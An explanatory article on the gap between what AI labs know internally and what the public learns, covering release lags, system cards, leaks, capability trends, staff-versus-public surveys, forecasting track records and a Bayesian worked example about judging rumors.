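# Public Perception, Insider Knowledge and the Reading of AI Lab News

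## What AI labs know and what reaches the public

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each works daily with internal models, which it has trained and may use itself but has not released, so its staff know things about AI that customers, journalists and most governments learn later or only in part. Some of this knowledge comes out in official documents, and some through leaks, which are disclosures of non-public information without the lab's approval. Much of the talk consists of rumors, which are claims whose origin or truth nobody has established. The most disputed claims are about unannounced breakthroughs, which are large advances that a lab has allegedly made and kept secret. Some people hype these claims beyond the available evidence. Others are skeptical and withhold belief, which is sometimes warranted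 but sometimes makes them miss real news.

### From training run to release

A new model begins with a training run, a computation that often lasts months. The longest part is usually pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict a very large amount of text. During the run, the only people who know anything about it are the team running it, their managers, and perhaps the suppliers of chips and power, who can guess at its scale. The public tends to hear about scale at launch or never. OpenAI disclosed that it had built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the computing), only when it launched the model on September 3, 2026, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also published a system card, the document in which a lab reports tests of a particular model. The *GPT-6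 Astra System Card* (2026) has three paragraphs on data and training, which don't give the size of the run or the date it ended.

The lab then turns the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, partly by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. "The model" can refer to any of several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, explains that the company takes snapshots at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. A researcher who tells a friend how the new model behaves may be describing a version that no customer will use.

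Many more people learn about an unreleased model once a lab's staff can use it, and each expansion of access adds people who could talk about it. Early signs during Mythos Preview's training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement on April 7. OpenAI also expanded access to Astra in stages, starting with tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use and then broader availability to employees as a coding agent.

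*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that labs' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that many of these policies centered on public deployment, although staff may have used the model for some time by then.

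Outside testers get access to models before release. METR, the research group Epoch AI and several government bodies all tested Mythos Preview. These testers know more than the public and less than the lab, and they are short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the cost of computing, and Anthropic conceded that one outside test of Mythos Preview's ability to automate AI research was "severely time constrained". Governments can also intervene before launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

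According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems labs run internally or what those systems can do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed that labs disclose these systems' capabilities, how they are used, the safety measures around them, and how labs govern them. Some of this information would go into public documents and some into private reports to regulators. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice now call for reports on the risks of internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. As a result, some officials will probably know things that ordinary readers still don't.

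Models are rarely released all at once, and some are never released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partner organizations, for defensive security work. OpenAI reportedly abandoned the launch of a successor to Astra after internal tests found safety problems. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" it does not intend to release, including "Model 2" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

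AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the lag before public release at months for the major models. In an online discussion titled *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, one participant estimated about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining to its release, and between two and nine months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on how one reads a remark by Anthropic's chief executive. The same participant doubted that the periods were getting longer. Mythos Preview's six weeks are counted from the start of internal use, well after pretraining ends, so they can't be compared directly with these figures. The participant's more important point was that if AI speeds up AI research, a lag of the same length will mean a larger difference in ability between internal and public models.

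### Access, experience and expectation

When people say that "insiders know something", they may have any of three gaps in mind.

The access gap is the simplest, since outsiders have not seen the internal model. This gap can be partial. According to *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI announced Astra on August 2, 2026, together with ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version. For the next month the public had the results but not the model, though major business customers had already seen a demonstration.

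The experience gap exists even among people who all have access to AI, because they use different products or old ones. Astra went first to selected organizations and then to paying users. OpenAI's *Recent news* page lists "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" under October 7, nearly five weeks after the launch. The same model can also reach people in different forms. Anthropic (2026) offered one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Some of the hacking scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came from a special access tier, and the default product would not reproduce them. Many people also don't adopt new models when they become available. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted the relatively low adoption of Fable 5. Someone who calls a lab's claims absurd because a chatbot made mistakes in their spreadsheet may be right about that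 chatbot, but the lab may be describing a different product.

The expectation gap concerns the future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many people would put it far lower. Clark may have seen something they haven't, but people who already expected fast progress are also more likely to take jobs at AI labs, and that would produce the same disagreement without any secret information. Access to a lab's internal data would not necessarily settle the disagreement either. *Over eight months of progress in two*, by an outside analyst, examines whether Anthropic's published scores for Mythos Preview marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic wrote that it did not know which, even with all of its own data.

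### How news gets out, and who gains

Labs control their announcements more fully than any other channel, including which outlet hears first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Labs gain customers, investors and recruits when people believe them. Their partners benefit too. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, carries praise from firms that had tested the model early and were building it into their own products. Warnings can also promote a model, because they suggest that it is powerful. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw both "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of AI speeding up its own work. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several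 weeks, which a purely promotional warning would not require. Outsiders can also check some announcements for themselves. When OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, mathematicians could judge the argument without access to the model.

System cards contain much more detail, and labs correct them in public. For example, Anthropic's changelog for the Mythos Preview card records the removal of a quotation that came from a different model. The lab gains a reputation for candor and a defense of its decision to release. Detail is still missing where readers most want it. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around four times. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders could not interpret the number without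 knowing what staff were asked or how long they had spent answering.

Risk reports are a lab's published assessments of the dangers of its models, sometimes including internal ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It came out on August 14 but covered events only to July 15, a delay that thezvi thought would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Outside reviewers can see more than the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a nonpublic supplement that included results from its internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research. A lab has reason to make a model sound formidable to customers at launch and manageable to regulators in a risk report.

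Staff posts on social media are quicker and vaguer. Employees often own a stake in the company, and they lose little if they hint at something big that never arrives. Leaked documents, such as the material on Mythos Preview that got out before its announcement, are stronger evidence because somebody wrote them for colleagues. Yet a draft can be out of date, and whoever passed it on chose that document over others. The publisher gets a scoop, and the lab may get free publicity, whether or not it wanted any.

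When a source is anonymous, the reporter knows who is talking but the reader doesn't, so the reader can't easily judge whether the source wants to warn the public, win an internal argument or lift the share price. Other outlets then repeat the story without what the reporter knew. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) supports its main claim with a link to a Reddit thread about a Wall Street Journal report. In its headline OpenAI drops the launch, but in the page's one-line summary OpenAI delays it. 董's *OpenAI押注Astra* relayed an X post saying Astra might be about to launch. The post relied on a journalist's report of closed previews for important customers, and OpenAI's executives were declining to give a date at the time. Accounts of that kind gain followers by being early and lose few for their mistakes, though this post turned out to be right.

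Hobbyists also search the code of apps and websites for the names of unreleased models. A name in the code is decent evidence that a lab is preparing something under that name, but almost no evidence of how good it is. The last channel is inference by outsiders from published scores, chip purchases, hiring and the spacing of past launches. These outsiders gain readers or a reputation for forecasting, and startling inferences spread further than dull ones. The advantage of such inferences is that anyone can redo the calculation.

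### What a capability trend predicts

Most such calculations use a capability trend, a line fitted to past models' scores and extended to predict the next model's score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example based on the length of software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the length has recently doubled roughly every four months.

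From a starting point of 12 hours, the trend predicts 24 hours after four months and 96 hours after a year. A new model that appears after four months and handles 24-hour tasks would be exactly on trend, though it would be twice as good on this measure as its predecessor and headlines would probably call it a leap. A model that handled 96-hour tasks at that point would be a surprise, because it would be eight months early.

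Whether a result is surprising, however, depends on which trend line it is compared with. Before the recent speed-up, task length had been doubling every seven months. That rate predicts about 18 hours after four months, so the 24-hour model would look ahead of schedule. These trends do change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

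Tests can also be too easy to measure a new model's abilities precisely. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic had the same problem with its own version of Epoch's index. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to the recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. Progress had apparently sped up, but there were too few hard benchmarks to determine by how much.

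### Three claims that travel together

Rumors about AI labs often combine several claims, for example that a training run has finished, that the model is far better than anyone expected, and that the singularity has begun. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one lends very little support to the next.

The best evidence that a training run has finished is its logs, but a reader can misread them. In one session recorded in the Mythos Preview card, the model told a user that a training run had completed 100% of its target. When the user doubted this, the model checked again and found that it had mistaken the target for the progress, and that the error rate was too high for a finished run anyway. A person repeating what a colleague said at lunch has even more room for error. Whether the claim is true also depends on which run it refers to. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement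 learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28, six days before it released Astra, so "Astra is finished" and "OpenAI is still training Astra" could both be true that week, depending on which version the speaker meant.

A claim that a model is far better than expected needs scores on tests hard enough to show the difference, and a prediction made beforehand. Excitement inside the lab is weak support. In the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it first looked, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic adds that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

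"The singularity has begun" is harder still, partly because people disagree about what "singularity" means. Most versions involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet" of the full version, in which AI designs its successor by itself. Because the claim is about what causes progress, a bend in a capability trend cannot establish it. Anthropic gave several reasons why the bend in its own trend did not show AI doubling the pace of progress. It traced the gains to human research through interviews with the staff involved. The bend also reflected work done with weaker models, before Mythos Preview existed. And a fourfold gain in people's output does not make research four times faster, because testing promising ideas at scale still takes scarce computing power. Anthropic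 estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

That is a sensible argument, and outsiders can at least dispute the estimate. But the interviews are the most direct evidence, and Anthropic admits they are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic again judged that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an effect on its internal research "in line with current trends", and METR's testing was consistent with that.

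## Surveys and scored forecasts

Anthropic has also compared its staff's expectations with the public's. In August 2026 it asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its employees mostly the same questions, and in October Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the comparison as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups gave very different answers about the next few years. A survey can't show which group is right, because that requires dated forecasts and someone to check them afterwards, as a few people have done.

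### What lab staff and the public expect

The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. It asked only what would be technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, and most of their large differences concerned 2030.

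| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less today | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only adults who use AI at work. These rows are hard to interpret because the two groups do different jobs. Anthropic employs many programmers, and AI is good at programming. A programmer who expects AI to take over 75% of the work and a nurse who expects 20% could both be right. Answers to the Nobel question are easier to compare because everyone is judging the same event, although people may differ about what would count. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to the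 makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. One person might call that an AI discovery and another a human discovery made with a tool.

According to 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary on a Korean machine learning forum, the polling firm Morning Consult drew Anthropic's public sample from an opt-in online panel. Adults who don't use the internet could not take part. Morning Consult weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not remove every difference between people who join panels and people who don't. Panel members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average adult. If so, the true gap could be somewhat wider than the published one.

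The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out of the percentages, which makes the public look more decided than it is. If the share on the Nobel question was in that range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said they expected such a discovery by 2030. Leaving out these answers can't explain the gap, however, because even if everyone who didn't know had said yes, the public's figure would have reached only about 52%.

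Self-selection among the staff is a more serious problem. Labs tend to attract people who already expected fast progress, and employees with strong views may have been more likely to answer an internal poll. The staff answers are also unweighted. So the 91% mixes what employees have learned inside the company with what they believed before they joined, and a single poll can't separate the two. Asking new hires the same questions in their first week and again a year later could help separate them, as could comparing staff who use internal models with staff who don't. Sacher and colleagues also say that the answers are not company plans or official forecasts.

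Morning Consult repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. With samples in the thousands, chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change. Between the surveys, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This may have persuaded some people, but two polls a month apart can't establish that. If the staff's views had not changed, the gap between the staff and the public would still have been 47 points.

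Sacher and colleagues then worked out what each person's answers would mean for the economy, using a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and productivity rises while displaced workers look for other jobs. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030. The median employee's answers implied 17.1%, above the 15% in the model's "extreme" scenario. An economy growing at 17.1% a year would double about every four and a half years (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*).

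Neither group stated those growth rates directly, and the employees might reject theirs if they saw it. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) would certainly reject the employees' rate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they argue that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way and will continue, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The public's implied answer is much closer to theirs than the staff's is. People who work with an unreleased model every day know something about the model, but they don't necessarily have special knowledge of how quickly hospitals change their procedures or how long it takes to build a power station. The public may not know either, and could have landed near the economists' figure by accident.

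Among both staff and the public, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labor market.

### Whether people underrate today's AI

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that there was already a gap in people's experience of AI. He said many people judge AI by free or outdated products. He also argued that because recent progress has been greatest in technical work, even people with good products may not notice it if they mostly ask for recipes or help with letters. One reason to expect this uneven progress is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a computer can check whether a program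 passes its tests much more easily than whether a letter is tactful.

Anthropic's survey seems to contradict Karpathy. If much of the public were judging AI by last year's free chatbot, they should have rated AI's current abilities well below how the staff rated them, and they didn't. An earlier and larger survey also seems to contradict him. In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks. Three-quarters said that it was as good as or better than humans at research. The lowest figure, for service and support, was 44%. These ratings of the AI of late 2025 make it hard to say that the public as a whole thought AI was useless.

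But the last row of the table above shows that the contradiction is only partial. Among people who use AI at work, the staff were more than twice as likely to say that it cut the time for a task by three-quarters or more. Karpathy described this kind of difference in present experience. It also seems to matter for the forecasts, because the survey's appendix shows that beliefs about time savings account for more of the gap in implied growth than any other factor. So Karpathy could be right about where the disagreement starts, even though the two groups rate AI's present ability similarly.

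The ratings are also imprecise, because two people can agree that AI writes software as well as a professional when one has in mind a ten-line script and the other a week-long project. Averages can hide errors, since overestimates and underestimates of AI cancel out. The percentages leave out people who answered "don't know", who probably include many of those with the least experience.

There are also reasons to be cautious about Karpathy's argument. Some of the difference in time savings must come from the kinds of work people do, and experiments with software developers have shown that people's estimates of their own speed are unreliable. Contact with AI is also more common than it was. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That figure doesn't show whether they used a free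 version or the latest paid one, and Karpathy's argument depends on that difference. A proper test would record which product each person uses, show them some real tasks, and ask them to predict whether the best current model would succeed.

Karpathy's explanation probably describes some people, such as the spreadsheet user who dismisses a lab's claims because of a chatbot's mistakes, better than it describes the general public. The survey gives little reason to think that the average American makes that error.

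Many AI researchers have complained that people overestimate AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 79% of respondents rejected the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. Brooks's panel took this to mean that people have too high an opinion of AI. The panel argued that most people are now meeting AI hype for the first time and lack the tools to judge the claims.

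That 79% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 36% of those who took the survey chose to answer the questions on this theme, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. People annoyed by hype have the most reason to answer questions about it. The statement also doesn't specify whose perception it means, or whether that perception is too high or too low, so a researcher who thought the public badly underrated AI would have rejected it too. Researchers also have interests here. In the same survey, 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. A scientist whose own subject has lost money and students to language models may be right about that and still not be a neutral judge of how good the models are. Finally, the chapter dates from early 2025, and AI has changed a good deal since then.

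Brooks's panel and Karpathy have more in common than their conclusions suggest. The panel borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If a language had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and nuclear submarines, almost anything said about "vehicles" would be true of only a few of them. An investor who sees AI solve an olympiad problem and concludes that it can run a warehouse wrongly treats different kinds of AI as one, and so does a skeptic who sees a free chatbot miscount letters and concludes that no AI could have proved a theorem.

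### Facts, values and distrust

A person can know exactly what AI can do and still dislike it. Surveys often don't separate knowledge of AI from attitudes toward it, and people then mistake a difference in values for a difference in knowledge.

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* helps separate public views from expert ones. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It recruited the public by randomly sampling home addresses, a stronger method than an opt-in panel. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, many of them at universities, so they are not equivalent to lab insiders. Their answers are unweighted, and Pew treats them as the views of only the experts who replied.

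Some of Pew's questions ask for predictions that can later be checked. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But for truck drivers, whose work engineers have spent years trying to automate, 62% of the experts expected losses, compared with 33% of the public. Neither greater fear among the public nor a lag behind the experts explains both results.

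Other questions mix a prediction with a judgment. In one, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public say that AI will have a positive impact on the United States. The two groups may expect different effects, or they may expect the same effects and value them differently. For example, two people who both expect AI to diagnose diseases better than doctors can still disagree about whether they want that. The same ambiguity affects the question on feelings, where 47% of experts but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned.

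Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups may be right, since people who build AI for a living are likely to gain from it. The gap reflects what each group expects for itself, so even full information about the models might not close it.

More recent polls show that Americans have not warmed to AI as it has improved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Again only 17% expected a positive impact, this time over ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People who say this have presumably noticed AI's progress. The same goes for respondents to the October index reported by Berkowitz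 (2026) in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*. They expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, and their overall sentiment stood at 42 out of 100.

Anthropic's own poll of 51,993 people is the strongest evidence against the suggestion, sometimes made by people at AI companies, that the public would trust them more if it understood the technology better. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43% for independent experts. Nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated it most capable. The heaviest users, who used AI daily both at work and at home, supported government involvement at about the same rate as everyone else (74% against 71%). Anthropic had little to gain from publishing these numbers, which makes them easier to believe.

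Education doesn't remove the worry either. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than those who had at most finished high school. Among Pew's experts, 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. The figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies. Where they work, and perhaps why they chose to work there, seems a better explanation for this 21-point gap than ignorance, since both groups are published AI researchers.

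Knowledge of AI goes along with somewhat different views of it, and may partly cause them. In Anthropic's poll, 54% of people who used AI daily at work feared job losses, against 70% of those who never used it at work. The heaviest users also trusted AI companies more than other people did and were less inclined to slow AI down. Anthropic suspects that early adopters were more optimistic to begin with. That is plausible, and the self-selection of Anthropic's staff raises the same problem. People who like a technology use it more, so one can't tell how much of their optimism came from using it.

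Some of the public's fears depend on facts. Two of the main fears in Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, are that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable and that it will erode basic human abilities. Evidence about AI safety could in principle change the first. But 64% of adults in Rainie and Anderson's survey agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. A better forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't relieve that fear, and might make it worse if AI advances as quickly as Anthropic's staff expect.

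Anthropic asked whether people trust AI companies to make decisions, not whether they believe the companies' announced results. Disliking OpenAI gives a reader no extra evidence that its mathematics is wrong, and someone who thinks a lab should never have built a model can still accept that the model did what the lab reported.

### How soon experts expect it

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, published a view from outside the labs, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April and May, it had asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

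These dates are far later than the forecast at a company where 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery within four years, and much of the difference comes from the questions. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by doing brilliant work once, in whichever science suits it best. To reach the institute's milestone, it must beat excellent practitioners at everything on a long list, so the date depends on the hardest occupation. AI could prove great theorems for twenty years and still do worse than the best family therapists. One person can therefore consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2029 and the institute's milestone in 2050.

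The median is also conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. Without that condition, it would be later for anyone who thinks AI might reach the milestone after 2100 or never. But the panel answered before the results of autumn 2026, and some members might give earlier dates now. Its answers are best read as evidence that experts outside the labs did not all expect AI to surpass humans across the board soon. Those experts might still have accepted a claim about one striking result.

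### How past forecasts have scored

Most respondents in the AAAI survey wanted the research community to keep a public record of predictions about AI and check it regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute has done something similar. In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, it ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and many shorter-term developments. In 2025 it reviewed the forecasts that could by then be checked, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

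The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Both groups had also forecast the best models' scores by mid-2025 on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the reading of long passages.

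| What happened by mid-2025 | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Such forecasts are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% gets 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95, both far worse than always answering 50%.

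A bad score on one question doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, however. Events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so a person who makes hundreds of forecasts will sometimes see one happen. The AI results are more worrying because the errors were all in the same direction. But the errors in the four rows are not independent, since someone who didn't foresee how quickly language models would improve at reasoning in 2022 would have missed on all of them.

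The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row, which supports the idea that knowing a field helps. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament shows that people who were good at forecasting in general were badly wrong about AI benchmarks, and that specialists were wrong by less. It doesn't show that optimists about technology are usually right, because the two groups also expected more progress than there was in some climate technologies.

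An earlier forecast was also too low. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they had expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, but it scored about 50%. Both records give forecasters good reason to take reports of surprisingly high test scores more seriously than intuition suggests.

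There is less evidence about the accuracy of the public's forecasts. Karger and colleagues (2025), who run the forecasting test *ForecastBench*, found that superforecasters did better than members of the public on the same questions. But the questions covered many subjects, mostly unrelated to AI, so the result doesn't show whether the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery are better judges of AI than the 61% who don't.

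Lab staff as a group don't seem to have a scored record, though theirs are the forecasts people most want to check. Individual insiders have made forecasts with dates. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. At Anthropic, which probably relies on AI for coding more than almost any other company, Zhou puts the share of merged code written by Claude in autumn 2026 at over 80%. Amodei was right about the direction and size of the change, and most people who laughed at the forecast would have given a figure much too low. But his dates were too early for the world's code as a whole, so the forecast's score depends a lot on how much weight timing gets.

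Forecasts about the use of AI have a different record from forecasts about its test scores. The AAAI panel mentions that research on how to help displaced truck drivers relied on predictions about self-driving trucks that proved wildly optimistic. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares what businesses told the Census Bureau about their future use of AI with what they then did, from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they predicted.

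This is a warning against simply correcting for the last mistake, because businesses that noticed in the first period that they always expected too much, and lowered their forecasts, would soon have expected too little. Benchmark forecasts could go wrong in the same way. People who were too skeptical in 2022 have had four years of surprises to learn from, and the superforecasters, who trailed the experts on every AI question in the tournament, now expect the institute's broad milestone three years earlier than the experts do.

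## Theories of how people judge unverified reports

Someone reading a rumor about an AI lab usually has only the report, their opinion of whoever posted it, and a rough sense of how often such things happen. Unlike a forecaster in a tournament, they may never find out whether they were right. Probability theory has rules for combining these kinds of evidence, but two careful people can follow them and still disagree. Economists and sociologists also have theories about how people copy one another and how their position or funding affects what they believe.

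### One rumor, two readers

Bayes' rule describes how much a report should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.7 is the same as odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the report. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the report is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind because of it.

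Suppose an unknown account posts that a lab has made an unannounced breakthrough. Before the post, Maya, who expects fast progress, thought such a breakthrough 70% likely, while Tom thought it 10% likely. Both give the account a 50% chance of being reliable, and they agree about how sources behave. A reliable source would have a 60% chance of posting the claim if it were true, since it might not hear the news or might keep quiet, and a 5% chance if it were false. An unreliable source posts whatever gets attention, so its chance of posting the claim is 30% either way. The numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

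Since Maya and Tom don't know which kind of source they have, they average over both kinds:

- If the claim is true, the probability of the post is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.
- If the claim is false, it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175.

The likelihood ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.175, or about 2.57. The post multiplies both people's odds by this ratio, raising Maya's from 2.33 to 6 (a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86) and Tom's from 0.11 to 0.29 (a probability of 0.22). They are still about as far apart as before.

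The post is also evidence about whether the account is reliable. If it is, Maya puts the probability of such a post at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, and Tom puts it at 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. If the account is unreliable, both put it at 0.3. Dividing by 0.3 gives likelihood ratios of 1.45 for Maya and 0.35 for Tom. Both began with even odds that the account was reliable, so these ratios are also their new odds.

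| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the breakthrough, before | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Belief in the breakthrough, after | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Trust in the account, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust in the account, after | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Maya trusts the account more because it posted something she would expect from a good source. Tom thinks a good source would rarely post this, while a careless one might well. With these numbers, reading the post should raise trust in the account for anyone whose prior is above about 45% and lower it for anyone whose prior is below that.

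A low prior isn't enough to discredit a source, however. A winning lottery number had one chance in millions of being drawn, yet nobody trusts a newspaper less for printing it, because a careless newspaper was just as unlikely to print that particular number. Tom's trust falls because careless accounts like to post about breakthroughs.

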